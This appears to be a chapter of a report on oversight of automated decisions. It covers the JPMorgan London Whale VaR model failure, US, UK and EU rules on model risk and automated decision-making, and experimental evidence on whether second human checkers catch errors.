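The office was already developing a new VaR model because it thought the old one overstated the risk. According to the task force, the London specialist who built the new model had never built one before and did not get all the help he asked for. On January 23, the trader he reported to in the same office emailed him to "keep the pressure" on the people reviewing the model (Business Insider, *How The London Whale Debacle Is Partly The Result Of An Error*). The bank's Model Review Group approved the model a week later. The office's reported VaR fell by about half, which ended the breach.

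If a limit stays the same while measured risk halves, traders can double their positions without asking anyone. Forensic Legibility, an anonymous website of case studies, argues that the reviewers asked whether the new method was defensible but gave too little weight to who was proposing it. The office had an obvious interest in a lower risk figure, and SR 11-7 had warned about this kind of user. The office could still have been right, and the old model may well have been too cautious. The bank could have kept using the old model for the limit until the new one had a record to compare with it.

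### What the reviewers examined, and what they left to others

| Party | What it did | What it left unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Model Review Group | Assessed the method and ran a short test against actual results | The software used for one step, and whether the office kept its promises |
| The office's own risk managers | Supported the new model and used its results | Much of its development and operation |
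| Valuation Control Group | Reviewed the traders' valuations of their positions | Enough of them to catch the first-quarter losses |
| OCC | Received the bank's risk reports | The reasons for repeated breaches of limits |

The Model Review Group compared the model's VaR with actual profits and losses on only some of the days in a two-month period. The developer told the group that the office lacked the data for a longer test. According to the task force, neither the group nor the office's risk managers objected.

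A test this short can easily miss a large error. Suppose a model's VaR is half what it should be and daily results follow a bell curve. Losses would exceed the VaR on about 21% of days instead of 5%. Over a year of 250 trading days, that is about 51 days instead of 12 or 13, which a reviewer would easily notice. Over 20 days, it is about four instead of one, and there is a 19% chance of two or fewer, which would look normal.

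The group did notice that staff had to complete the spreadsheets by copying and pasting data from one to another. It considered this prone to error, and its approval included a plan for the office to automate the process, but the office never did so. According to the task force, people kept changing the formulas and code without adequate controls.

SR 11-7 would have allowed the bank to use a model with serious deficiencies only under tight constraints until it had fixed them. The bank's plan to automate the model was a weak constraint because it had no enforced deadline. Staff who received the daily VaR could reasonably have thought that the group's concerns had been dealt with, since the model was approved and in use. As with Wells Fargo's repair, somebody needed to check on a set date that the automation was in place, and to have the authority to withdraw the model if it wasn't.

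The clearest example of assumed verification involved the software for pricing the derivatives, one step in the VaR calculation. The Model Review Group assumed that the office was using a commercial program the bank had already approved, but the office was using one that the model's developer had written himself and that the group had never reviewed. The group learned this only after it had approved the VaR model. It could have avoided the mistake by asking for the program's name or by watching someone produce one day's VaR from start to finish.

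The office's risk managers were closer to the daily work, but the task force criticised them for seeing themselves mainly as consumers of the model. They could therefore leave its accuracy to the Model Review Group, which depended on the office to run the model properly. The report is the bank's own account of its failure, and confusion over roles is easier for a bank to admit than deliberate manipulation. Its criticism of the risk managers is still credible because it is specific and reflects badly on the bank.

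The task force also found some evidence that pressure from the trading office had hurried the Model Review Group and may have made it readier to overlook the operational flaws. The group was separate from the traders and could have refused to approve the model, so it formally met two of SR 11-7's conditions. A clearer list of duties might have prevented the confusion about the pricing program, but it would not have made it easier for the group to resist pressure from the traders.

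### A sum in place of an average

The model used daily changes in several rates, including default rates implied by market prices. The developer meant to divide each change by the average of the old and new rates. According to Forensic Legibility's summary of the task force's findings, the spreadsheet divided by the sum of the two rates instead.

The sum of two numbers is always twice their average. Suppose a rate rises from 2.0% to 2.2%. Dividing the difference, 0.2, by the average, 2.1, gives a change of 9.5%. Dividing it by the sum, 4.2, gives 4.8%. If every daily change is calculated using the sum, the rates appear half as volatile as they are. The Senate report quotes the task force's conclusion that the error likely had the effect of "muting volatility by a factor of two".

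Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013) also reported that the error lowered the VaR. The error explains at most part of the drop of about half in January, because the office had designed the new model to produce lower figures than the old one. The task force could not establish how much the error lowered the VaR, whether it affected every instrument or when it entered the spreadsheet.

A fair judgment of the reviewers depends on when the error entered the spreadsheet. If it was there before the approval, someone who recalculated a single change by hand would have found it, much as one lawyer's invoice would have exposed the error in Wells Fargo's fee formula. If it appeared later, the Model Review Group may have approved a correct formula. Only checks on the model in use could then have caught the error, and with a log of changes the reviewer would have known where to look. The bank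 discovered the error only after it had decided to stop using the model.

### The effect on reported risk and losses

In April 2012 the bank reported that the office's average VaR for the first quarter was $67 million. In May it went back to the old model and revised the figure to $129 million. On May 10 it disclosed that the portfolio had lost about $2 billion since the start of the second quarter. According to an order from the SEC, the US securities regulator, the bank stated in its quarterly report that same day that its controls over what it disclosed to investors were effective.

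Losses grew to nearly $6 billion over the following months. The SEC found that some first-quarter losses had gone undetected partly because the Valuation Control Group was ineffective. So two separate checks on the office's numbers, one on risk and one on the value of its positions, failed in the same quarter.

The model did not choose the trades, and nobody can say how much of the loss a correct VaR would have prevented. It would probably have continued to show the portfolio over its limit in February and March, while the traders were still adding to it, and given senior managers a reason to intervene, though they might have ignored it. According to the Senate report, the office breached its various risk limits and warning levels more than 330 times in the first four months of 2012, and the bank did not make the traders cut their positions. The report also criticised the OCC for failing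 to investigate the breaches.

Dolfing (2024) writes that regulators eventually fined JPMorgan $1.02 billion. The OCC imposed $300 million of that for faults including inadequate oversight and poor risk management. The bank had also agreed to orders from the Federal Reserve and the OCC in January 2013. In a later filing, JPMorgan stated that many of the changes these orders required were consistent with its own task force's recommendations.

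### What replaced SR 11-7 in April 2026

On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the 2011 guidance with a shorter text. The Federal Reserve attached it to SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The OCC announced it in Bulletin 2026-13, *Model Risk Management* (2026), which also withdrew the agency's handbook on model risk and its 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models.

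| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Main audience | All supervised banks, in proportion to size and model use | Banks with more than $30 billion in assets |
| Accountability | A model owner in the business unit | Clear roles, with individuals responsible for key activities |
| Validation | Independent of development and use, with authority to challenge | Rigour matters more than organisational structure |
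| Internal audit | A detailed list of checks | A general evaluation, where the bank uses audit for this purpose |
| Regular review | At least once a year | As often as the model warrants |
| Model inventory | Includes the names of responsible people | Enough information to understand the risks |

The new text keeps effective challenge but lists independence where SR 11-7 listed incentives. It also says supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, although they can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

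There is a reasonable case for this flexibility. A bank that uses a few simple models may gain little from a separate validation department, and reviewing an unimportant model every year takes time from reviewing more important ones. The OCC had already clarified in 2025 that its guidance did not require community banks to validate their models every year. JPMorgan's failure also supports flexibility about structure, because the bank had a separate review group, which approved the model after a short test.

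The worry is that the new text leaves each bank to work out more of the assignments. It still recommends "well-defined accountability", so a careful bank could keep everything it built under SR 11-7. But it no longer describes a model owner who must ensure that validation has happened, or control staff with the authority to restrict a model. It also drops the advice that auditors should verify validation records. An auditor who did that at JPMorgan could have asked what had become of the plan to automate the spreadsheets. A bank could follow the 2026 text and still have nobody who expects to ask that question. It is too early to tell whether banks will use the freedom to focus their reviews or to do fewer of them.

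The definition of a model has also narrowed. It excludes simple arithmetic, "such as those found within spreadsheets", and rule-based software with no underlying statistical, economic or financial theory. JPMorgan's VaR model ran in spreadsheets but would still count, because it applied statistical theory. Wells Fargo's loan-modification tool is harder to classify. Its test of a loan's present value rests on financial theory, but choosing the smaller of two fees is simple arithmetic. A bank that treated such a step as outside the guidance could leave it out of validation, even though Wells Fargo's mistake in that step led to people losing their homes.

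The guidance also excludes generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which carries out multi-step tasks with some autonomy. The agencies call both "novel and rapidly evolving". Other AI models remain covered, so the guidance would apply to a machine-learning model that predicts defaults but not to a chatbot that summarises loan files for the officer who decides. The agencies expect each bank to determine controls for the excluded tools through its own risk management. In April 2026 they announced plans to issue a request for information "in the near future", which would gather views on model risk and banks' use of AI, including both excluded kinds, but would not assign anyone to review them.

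### A named senior manager in the UK

The UK has put more emphasis on personal accountability. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, published its statement SS1/23, which took effect in May 2024. It applies to banks that have permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. Each must give a named senior manager overall responsibility for managing its model risk. Under the UK's wider rules for senior managers, regulators can take action against that manager individually.

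At JPMorgan, a manager in this position would have had a strong reason to find out whether the office had automated the spreadsheets, and enough seniority to resist the traders. She would therefore have been less likely to become a moral crumple zone than Detroit's detective, who realised her mistake but could not get the charges dropped. But a large bank has hundreds of models or more, and one senior manager cannot check all their formulas. She is accountable for the system of review, while other people have to check the individual spreadsheets.

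## European law on who decides and who reviews a credit score

A bank can hold a senior manager responsible for its own models, but many lenders buy credit scores from another company. These lenders cannot see how that company calculated the score, which it does without seeing the loan application. The EU's highest court ruled on this arrangement in December 2023, in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA.

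According to *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), a lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase some entries that she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her what her score was and described its methods in broad terms, but it withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

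### How a score became a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may make such a decision only if a contract with the person makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human intervention, give her view and contest the decision. She is also entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

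If SCHUFA was right that it had made no decision, OQ could not get that information from anyone. SCHUFA would not have to explain a decision, and the bank that had made one would generally not know how the bureau calculated the score. The German court that referred the case called this a gap in legal protection.

The case was about who owed OQ an explanation. The gap resembles assumed verification because each company could say the other was responsible. But the court didn't say that OQ's score was wrong, or that either company believed the other had checked it.

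The Court closed the gap by treating the score itself as a decision. It reasoned that "decision" is broad enough to include the result of a calculation, and that SCHUFA's calculation was automated. The score also had a significant effect because, as the German court had found, banks refuse almost every consumer whose score is too low. A bureau that calculates a score therefore makes an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. On this reasoning, a bank employee's signature on the refusal would not take the bureau outside Article 22.

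The Court did not define "strongly". The same score could count as a decision if one bank almost always follows it, but not if another treats it as one factor among many. The bureau's legal position therefore depends on how banks use its scores, which it may not know.

### What has changed since the ruling

Once the score counted as a decision, SCHUFA needed one of the three exceptions. The only German law that might have authorised its scoring was section 31 of the Federal Data Protection Act, and the referring court seriously doubted that this section was compatible with EU law. The Court of Justice left that question to the German court. In 2024 the German government proposed new scoring rules to replace the section, but the parliamentary term ended before the bill passed.

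A second ruling, in February 2025, dealt with trade secrets. According to Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, an organisation must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, and must take any claim of secrecy to the authority or court instead of refusing to answer. Three months later, an Austrian court gave a credit agency four weeks to provide a proper explanation. Such an explanation makes it easier for someone in OQ's position to find out that, for example, her score includes another person's debt, but it would not help her discover that the bureau underestimates everyone's risk.

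Regulators have also enforced Article 22. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber about €825 million. According to Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026), Uber's process automatically suspended drivers with low customer ratings or suspected fraud. Uber has appealed. It is probably easier for an authority to prove that no human took part in a decision than to prove that a human took part without thinking, which is the more likely failure at a bank.

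### The AI Act's division of labour

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, divides responsibility for human oversight between the provider, which develops an AI system and puts it on the market or into use under its own name, and the deployer, which uses the system. The Act classes the assessment of people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use, except for systems that detect financial fraud.

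Under Article 14, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. These people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice anomalies, interpret its output, and override or stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, although Parasuraman and Manzey's review suggests awareness alone will not prevent it. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

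If a lender buys a scoring system, the supplier might have to explain that the system's estimates came from customers with steady salaries and provide a way to override it. The lender would have to choose the loan officers, train them and give them the authority to depart from the score. A lender that punished officers for every override would not have given them that authority.

The Act also rules out an argument like SCHUFA's. A system on the high-risk list can sometimes be exempt from the duties if it performs only a preparatory task, but not if it profiles people, as credit scoring does.

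The division is less clear when a bureau builds a system, runs it and sells only the scores. The bureau is then the provider and probably also the deployer. The bank receives a number and arguably doesn't use the system, so unless it puts the score into a high-risk system of its own, it may not have to assign a human overseer under Article 26. The overseer at the bureau would then not see the applicant's payslips, and the loan officer who sees them might have no role under the Act.

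Software that only carries out rules written by people is generally outside the Act, so Wells Fargo's loan-modification tool would probably not be covered. Article 22 of the GDPR has no such limit.

None of these duties applies to credit scoring yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect that July and postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

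### Why two people must confirm a face match but not a credit score

The Act has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in security camera footage against a database. Under Article 14(5), a deployer may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it.

The Act's preamble justifies the rule by the serious consequences of a wrong match, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because a wrongly refused mortgage can be serious too. Another difference is that an identification is a single claim about two images, which a second person can examine. Two loan officers reading the same file might catch more forged payslips than one, but requiring two for loans would be expensive, and they would still miss the constructed lender's doubled risks.

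The Act does not define "separately". According to the preamble, the two people may work for the same organisation, one of them may be the system's operator, and automatic logs of their separate verifications can be enough. Each person therefore has to verify the match herself, and a second signature on the first person's report should not be enough. But the rule doesn't expressly bar the second person from knowing the first one's answer while verifying the match.

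That distinction is central to how *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) discusses second checkers. The paper comes from the European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data. In a sequential check, a second person reviews the first person's decision, while in a parallel check both people decide without knowing the other's decision. Only the parallel check is independent. Detroit's analysts worked sequentially, and a European deployer could argue that a similar procedure satisfies Article 14(5) if the second analyst makes her own comparison.

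EU or national lawmakers can exempt policing, migration, border control and asylum from the two-confirmation requirement if they consider it disproportionate. An innocent person might therefore lose the protection in cases like Detroit's, where a false match can lead to an arrest.

### How to tell real review from nominal review

The EDPS paper discusses when human oversight works but gives no legal interpretation. It defines "meaningful" oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of the system's decisions. By that definition, a reviewer who reads every file but never improves a decision is not providing meaningful oversight.

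The paper adopts the four conditions from Sterz and colleagues described earlier. One of its examples of weak oversight is a Polish system that, between 2014 and 2019, sorted unemployed people into three categories to decide how much help they got. Employment advisers could formally override the category, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

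Where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the paper recommends a "presumption of automation", under which the organisation should treat the system as if it were deciding alone and set up oversight accordingly. This is close to the Court's reasoning in SCHUFA, applied inside one organisation.

Auditors could test for such reliance by measuring how often reviewers agree with the system. The EDPS cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish tool for assessing the risk of domestic violence, which found that police followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. The paper accepts that this rate might reflect justified trust.

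How often a reviewer agrees with a system is, on its own, a poor measure of how well they review. Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions, 40 of them wrong, and two reviewers each override 40, so both agree with it 96% of the time. A perfect reviewer overrides the 40 wrong decisions. A careless one picks 40 at random to appear diligent, which on average corrects fewer than two wrong decisions and overturns about 38 correct ones.

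Planting known errors is a better test. The EDPS gives the example of airport security, where software inserts images of fictional weapons into X-ray scans and tells the screener whether she caught them. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a follow-up for EU institutions, includes similar exercises and asks organisations to record how accurately and quickly people respond. It also suggests

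- testing how well reviewers decide without the system
- setting a maximum workload for each shift
- letting reviewers halt the whole system, without fear of reprisal, if they suspect a systemic fault
- having more than one person independently oversee high-stakes decisions
- reassessing the oversight procedure whenever the system changes.

The power to halt the system would have been useful at Wells Fargo, where one wrong formula affected many borrowers. The last item might have prompted someone at the constructed lender to ask whether anyone had validated the second version of its model. But the checklist is a self-assessment tool, and the EDPS says it is not a formal test of compliance.

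Planted errors test only for the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant. A lender that puts forged payslips in its files will learn whether its officers notice forged payslips. To test for the doubled risk, it would have to give a reviewer a batch of forecasts and defaults that do not match and see whether she reports the mismatch.

The checklist also recommends sampling the decision logs, for example at a rate of 10%. For the constructed lender, a typical sample would contain 800 approved loans with 33 forecast defaults. A reviewer with only the logs from the day of each decision could read all 800 and find nothing wrong. If she also had the outcomes a year later, she would find about 66 defaults, almost six standard deviations above the forecast if defaults are independent. The EDPS warns that sampling finds harm only after it has happened, but this error can be found only once the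 outcomes are known.

Both EDPS documents caution that oversight cannot make up for a badly designed system. Data protection authorities from around the world took the same position in the Global Privacy Assembly's *Human oversight of automated decisions* (2025), and added that an overseer needs access to all the information relevant to a decision. A loan officer might reasonably take this to mean everything in the applicant's file, and never ask how earlier borrowers with the same score fared.

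### The UK's test of "meaningful human involvement"

The UK kept Article 22 after leaving the EU but has now replaced it. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling. The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026.

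UK lenders can now generally automate significant decisions, with tighter limits for sensitive data such as health records. They must inform the people affected and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. According to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*, the UK regulator describes this as a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". A lender whose human review turns out to be nominal therefore faces less legal risk in the UK, where it must provide these safeguards, than in the EU, where it has broken a prohibition unless a valid exception applies.

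The Act doesn't define "meaningful". Its rules for the intelligence services use a different test, under which a decision is entirely automated only if no human had an "opportunity" to accept, reject or influence it. A loan officer who approves hundreds of files without opening them would have had that opportunity. Parliament chose different words for other organisations, so it presumably expected more of them than an unused chance to intervene.

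The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published draft guidance on the test in March 2026. Under the draft, the ICO considers whether a trained person reviews the decision while it can still change and is able to alter it (Leiu, 2026, *Automated decision-making*). Inside Privacy reports that designing or building the system does not count as human involvement.

In November 2026, the ICO was still calling its guidance forthcoming (*AdTech 3.0*, 2026). It must also write a statutory code, which courts will have to take into account. That code is not expected to take effect until 2027, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*. Ministers can also specify by regulation what counts as meaningful involvement.

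Whether a credit bureau's score is itself a decision is also unsettled in the UK. British courts may consider the SCHUFA judgment but do not have to follow it. The ICO's draft guidance, in *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM*, describes a decision as a conclusion that may influence actions taken. A credit score seems to fit that description.

### Which error the reviewer must be able to find

The GDPR and the AI Act specify the reviewer's position in more detail than what she is supposed to find. Levitina (2024) makes a related criticism in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, arguing that both laws neglect the quality of oversight and how overseers fit into an organisation's governance.

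| Error | Who could find it | Do these laws require that check? |
|---|---|---|
| Another person's debt in an applicant's record | The applicant, once she gets an explanation | A human must intervene if she asks, where the safeguards apply |
| A forged payslip | A loan officer reading the file | Not specifically |
| A false face match | Two people comparing the images | Yes, under Article 14(5), with exceptions |
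| Predicted risks that are half the true ones | Someone comparing forecasts with defaults | Only in general terms |

The right to contest a decision is a poor remedy for the last error. The people the hypothetical lender harmed were borrowers it had approved, and someone who has just received a loan has no reason to ask for a human review. By the time she defaults, she is likely to blame her own circumstances.

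Some general duties in the AI Act could lead to a pooled review. A provider must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, state the metrics it used and monitor the system's performance after the sale. The deployer must also monitor the system. But the Act doesn't specify which measure of accuracy to use for credit scores, so a provider could report the AUC, which doesn't measure calibration. The lender could then assign trained officers with the power to override any score, and still have nobody comparing the forecasts with the defaults.

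EU banking law has a more specific rule. Banks that use their own models to calculate how much capital they need must regularly compare estimated default probabilities with actual default rates in each risk grade. If the actual rate falls outside the expected range, they must analyse why. This comparison would have exposed the constructed lender's error, but the rule exists to protect the bank's capital. It does not apply to a credit bureau, or to a lender that uses a model only to decide who gets a loan.

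## Experiments on adding a second checker

The AI Act requires two people to confirm a face match, on the assumption that the second may catch an error the first misses. How much the second person helps depends on whether both work as hard as they would alone and whether they tend to miss the same errors.

Suppose one checker misses 20% of errors. If a second checker is just as good and their misses are independent, they both miss an error 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). This is the usual argument for adding a second checker, but it is easy to lose most of the benefit.

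| Checkers | Each one catches | Errors that get past all of them |
|---|---|---|
| One | 80% | 20% |
| Two, independent and diligent | 80% | 4% |
| Two, each relaxing because of the other | 60% and 50% | 20% |
| Two diligent ones, with a tenth of errors invisible to both | 80% | about 11% |
| Three diligent ones, with the same tenth invisible | 80% | about 10% |

If the two checkers relax and catch only 60% and 50% of errors, together they miss 0.4 × 0.5, or 20%, and the organisation is paying two people to catch no more than one would alone. The same happens if each catches about 55%.

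Some errors may be invisible to both checkers, for example because both read the same screen and the screen doesn't show those errors. If ten errors in every 100 are invisible, a checker who catches 80% overall must catch 80 of the 90 visible ones, or 89%. Two such checkers together miss only about one visible error, but they also miss all ten invisible ones. A third checker barely helps, because only about one visible error is left to catch. The constructed lender's doubled risks were an extreme case, because no number of loan officers reading single files could have found them.

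The result also depends on what happens when the checkers disagree. The table assumes that either one can stop an output. If both have to object, two independent checkers catch 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, of errors, fewer than one checker catches alone. An organisation might still choose that rule to reduce false alarms. If each checker wrongly objects to 5% of correct outputs, letting either one stop an output holds up almost 10% of the correct ones.

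### How extra safeguards can backfire

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts urged the US Congress to put more guards at nuclear facilities. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that more guards could make the facilities less safe, for three reasons.

Adding safeguards can backfire in three ways. The first is common-mode error, in which a single fault defeats several safeguards at once. A guard who secretly works for thieves can cause this, and each added guard raises the chance of having one. If each guard has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being disloyal, the chance of at least one traitor is about 10% with 100 guards and 18% with 200. The second is social shirking, which is similar to diffusion of responsibility, where people do less because they expect others to act. The third is overcompensation, in which people take more risks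 because they feel better protected.

*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) tested these ideas in a computer simulation of a simple security system. Adding guards could make the system less safe because of common-mode error, and shirking made the effect worse. Overcompensation did not make the system backfire. The simulation shows that Sagan's argument is coherent, but it does not measure how much real guards shirk.

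A second reviewer of loan files is much less dangerous than a disloyal guard, but she can still do harm if she is able to change a correct output, or if managers drop another check because they now have her. Sagan's argument implies only that an organisation can't assume extra checkers help, not that they are usually harmful.

### Pairs who watch the same machine

Experiments on automation have tested whether pairs get the benefit expected from the arithmetic. In the follow-up to Skitka's flying experiment, a second crew member made no difference. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka et al., 2000) appears to report the same study.

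The 144 students formed 48 pairs and 48 one-person crews. In each pair, the pilot steered and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot helped watch the instruments and did two-digit multiplications, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. The automated aid again failed to announce six events and gave six wrong directives.

Crews missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed an average of 3.25 of the wrong directives. Neither number differed significantly between pairs and individuals. If two people had each missed 31% of the events independently, they would together have missed about 0.6 of the six. With 48 crews in each group, the experiment should have detected a difference that large. Neither telling students that they must verify every directive nor putting the word "Verify" beside each one made a significant difference.

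The experiment doesn't show why the co-pilot added so little. He may have relaxed, or the multiplications may have distracted him. He also had to tell the pilot about anything he noticed, since he couldn't respond to it himself.

Researchers at the Technische Universität Berlin measured each person's effort more directly. In *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, some participants monitored an automated process alone, while others believed that a crewmate was monitoring it too. The second group cross-checked the automation less and was more likely to miss an unexpected failure. In a similar experiment, which Cymek, Jahn and Manzey describe in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, 36 participants did the work of control room operators at a chemical plant. Those with a partner cross-checked so much less that the two partners together made no more checks than one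 person working alone.

In two further experiments, Cymek (*Redundant Automation Monitoring*, 2018) found that people who worked in pairs and expected only the team's performance to be evaluated noticed 25% fewer automation failures than people who worked alone. Even when the failures both partners noticed were combined, the pairs did no better than individuals.

A 25% drop would not normally cancel the benefit of a partner. If a person alone finds 80% of failures and each member of a pair finds 60%, the pair together still finds 84%, provided their misses are independent. The benefit disappears only if a person alone finds about 89% or more. So either the individuals in Cymek's experiments were finding nearly every failure, or partners tended to miss the same ones, or the pairs' advantage was too small for the experiments to detect.

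Cymek told other pairs to expect feedback on each person's performance. Members of these pairs each monitored the automation about as well as people working alone, and together the pairs did better than individuals. This supports the expectation of Latané and colleagues, which they had not tested, that people keep up their effort when their contributions are identifiable. It also fits Skitka's result, because only the pilot pressed buttons in that study and the record did not show which crew member had noticed an event.

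The feedback was due straight after the experiment. A reviewer whose mistakes are discovered a year later, if at all, may have much less reason to keep watching.

### Inspecting circuit boards after a robot

People who review a model's output usually work after the model or a colleague has given an answer. *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) summarises a 2022 experiment in which two people checked the quality of chemical products one after the other. When the first person made almost no errors, the second checked less often as time went on and missed more of the remaining defects than people who worked alone.

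Their own experiment replaced the first person with a robot arm. The analysis covered 42 students, who searched images of 320 circuit boards for cracked capacitors, scratches and soldering faults. One group worked alone on unmarked boards. The other saw the same boards with red marks around the defects the robot had supposedly found. The robot marked every defect on the first 240 boards, then missed five on the last 80.

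Students working alone found an average of 4.23 of those five defects, and students working after the robot found 3.30. The images were blurred, and the students had to move a small window across them to bring each part into focus, so the experimenters could record where they searched and for how long. The two groups did not differ measurably in where or how long they searched. They reported similar effort and felt similarly responsible for the task.

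Students who followed the robot probably looked at the defects without taking them in. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch cite earlier research in which most pilots scanned a cockpit display but failed to notice that the aircraft was in the wrong mode. If people who review model outputs do the same, an organisation can't detect it by recording how long they keep a file open. Asking them won't help much either, just as it didn't with Darley and Latané's students.

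The second check was still worth having. The robot marked 91 of the 96 defects, and students working alone found about 80% of all defects. Together, the robot and a student working after it would find about 94.3 of the 96.

A student who hadn't seen the robot's marks would have added even more. Adding the 4.23 defects that the other group found to the robot's 91 gives 95.2, so on average 0.8 defects would get past both checkers instead of 1.7. The students in the two groups spent about the same time searching. Somebody would have to compare the two sets of marks, but that is much quicker than searching a board.

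This comparison comes close to a test of independent checking, but the students who saw the marks also knew they were in a team with the robot, so either fact could have caused the drop. The evidence is also thin, consisting of five defects at the end of one session. The reported *p*-value of .029 seems to come from a one-sided test. A two-sided test would give about .07, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 7% of the time.

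Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch describe an earlier experiment in which Onnasch and Panayotidis had people put cotton balls of the right number and colour into gift bags, alone or with a human or robot partner. People filled as many bags and made no more mistakes with a partner than alone, although those with a robot tended to report less effort. Reviewing a model's output is more like looking for a hairline crack than filling bags, because it takes attention that nobody can see, whereas anyone can count filled bags.

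### Independent and primed checks of medicines

Hospitals have used second checkers for decades, usually by having two nurses check a drug before one gives it to a patient. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), a US patient-safety organisation, contrasts independent double-checks with primed ones in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers* (2019). In a primed check, the two people work together, or one suggests what the other should find.

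Suppose a child weighs 12 kg and needs 10 mg of a drug per kilogram, or 120 mg. The first nurse misreads the weight as 21 kg and prepares 210 mg. If she asks a colleague to confirm that 10 times 21 is 210, he will probably agree. If he reads the chart and calculates the dose himself, he gets 120 mg, and they find the error. If the chart has the wrong weight, they will agree on a wrong dose unless one of them weighs the child.

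The second analyst in Detroit made a primed check by this definition. Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2020) report in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* that most nurses do the same. Observers followed 298 nurses in a children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients. A reviewer who didn't know how the nurses had checked each dose then compared the observations with the medical records to find errors.

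| Check on the 3,563 doses that required two nurses | Doses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 36 | 1.0% |
| Primed | 3,296 | 92.5% |
| Incomplete or none | 231 | 6.5% |

Westbrook and colleagues found that nurses' compliance with the double-checking policy was over 93%, but compliance doesn't measure whether checking reduces errors. Where the policy required a double-check, they found no significant association between checking and errors. The odds of an error (the number of doses with an error divided by the number without one) were 11% lower with a double-check. The 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 21% higher, so a moderate benefit remains possible. The study included only 36 independent checks, too few to establish whether independent checks work.

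For another 1,577 doses, double-checking was optional, and nurses chose to do it for 416. The odds of an error were 29% lower with a double-check, a statistically significant difference. A nurse who voluntarily asks for a check may have a specific doubt, and her colleague may then look more carefully. But more careful nurses may also be more likely to ask, in which case their own care could explain the result.

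The opposite bias may have affected the required checks. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which nurses knowingly skipped the double-check when they thought the risk was low. If nurses did this in Westbrook's hospital, the unchecked doses would have been the easier ones, and the comparison would understate the benefit of checking.

### Why reviewers of the same evidence disagree

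Systematic reviews have not settled whether double-checking reduces medication errors. Alsulami, Conroy and Choonara (2012), in *Double checking the administration of medicines*, had only limited evidence to examine. Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2019), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, found 13 studies and rated three as good. They concluded that there was insufficient evidence that double-checking reduces errors. ISMP replied that the review gave hospitals no reason to abandon independent double-checks for the most dangerous drugs.

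Part of the disagreement is about one small trial. Douglass and colleagues planted two errors in a simulation, then randomly assigned 43 pairs of nurses to give the simulated patient either a drug that required a double-check or one that did not.

| Planted error | Found with a single check | Found with a double-check |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose | 9% | 33% |
| Wrong drug | 54% | 100% |

Koyama and colleagues count this trial as showing no significant association, whereas ISMP counts it as positive. The differences are large, but with about 21 pairs in each group, the gap for the wrong dose is only about five pairs. The two groups also gave different drugs, insulin and midazolam, so nurses may have been more careful with insulin. Even with a double-check, two-thirds of the pairs missed the wrong dose.

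In other cases in the trial, the first nurse suspected an error, but a more experienced second nurse talked her out of acting on it. The first nurse would have caught these errors alone, but they got through because both nurses had to agree before anything happened.

ISMP also argues that all seven studies that tested for an effect found fewer errors with double-checking, but this count overstates the evidence. In one of the seven, which covered 12 rural hospitals, 9 of 10 errors reached the patient despite a double-check, compared with 16 of 23 after a single check. In another, researchers counted errors from nurses' anonymous reports when two nurses had checked, but from medical records when only one had. People fail to report many of their own errors, so this method would make double-checking look better than it was.

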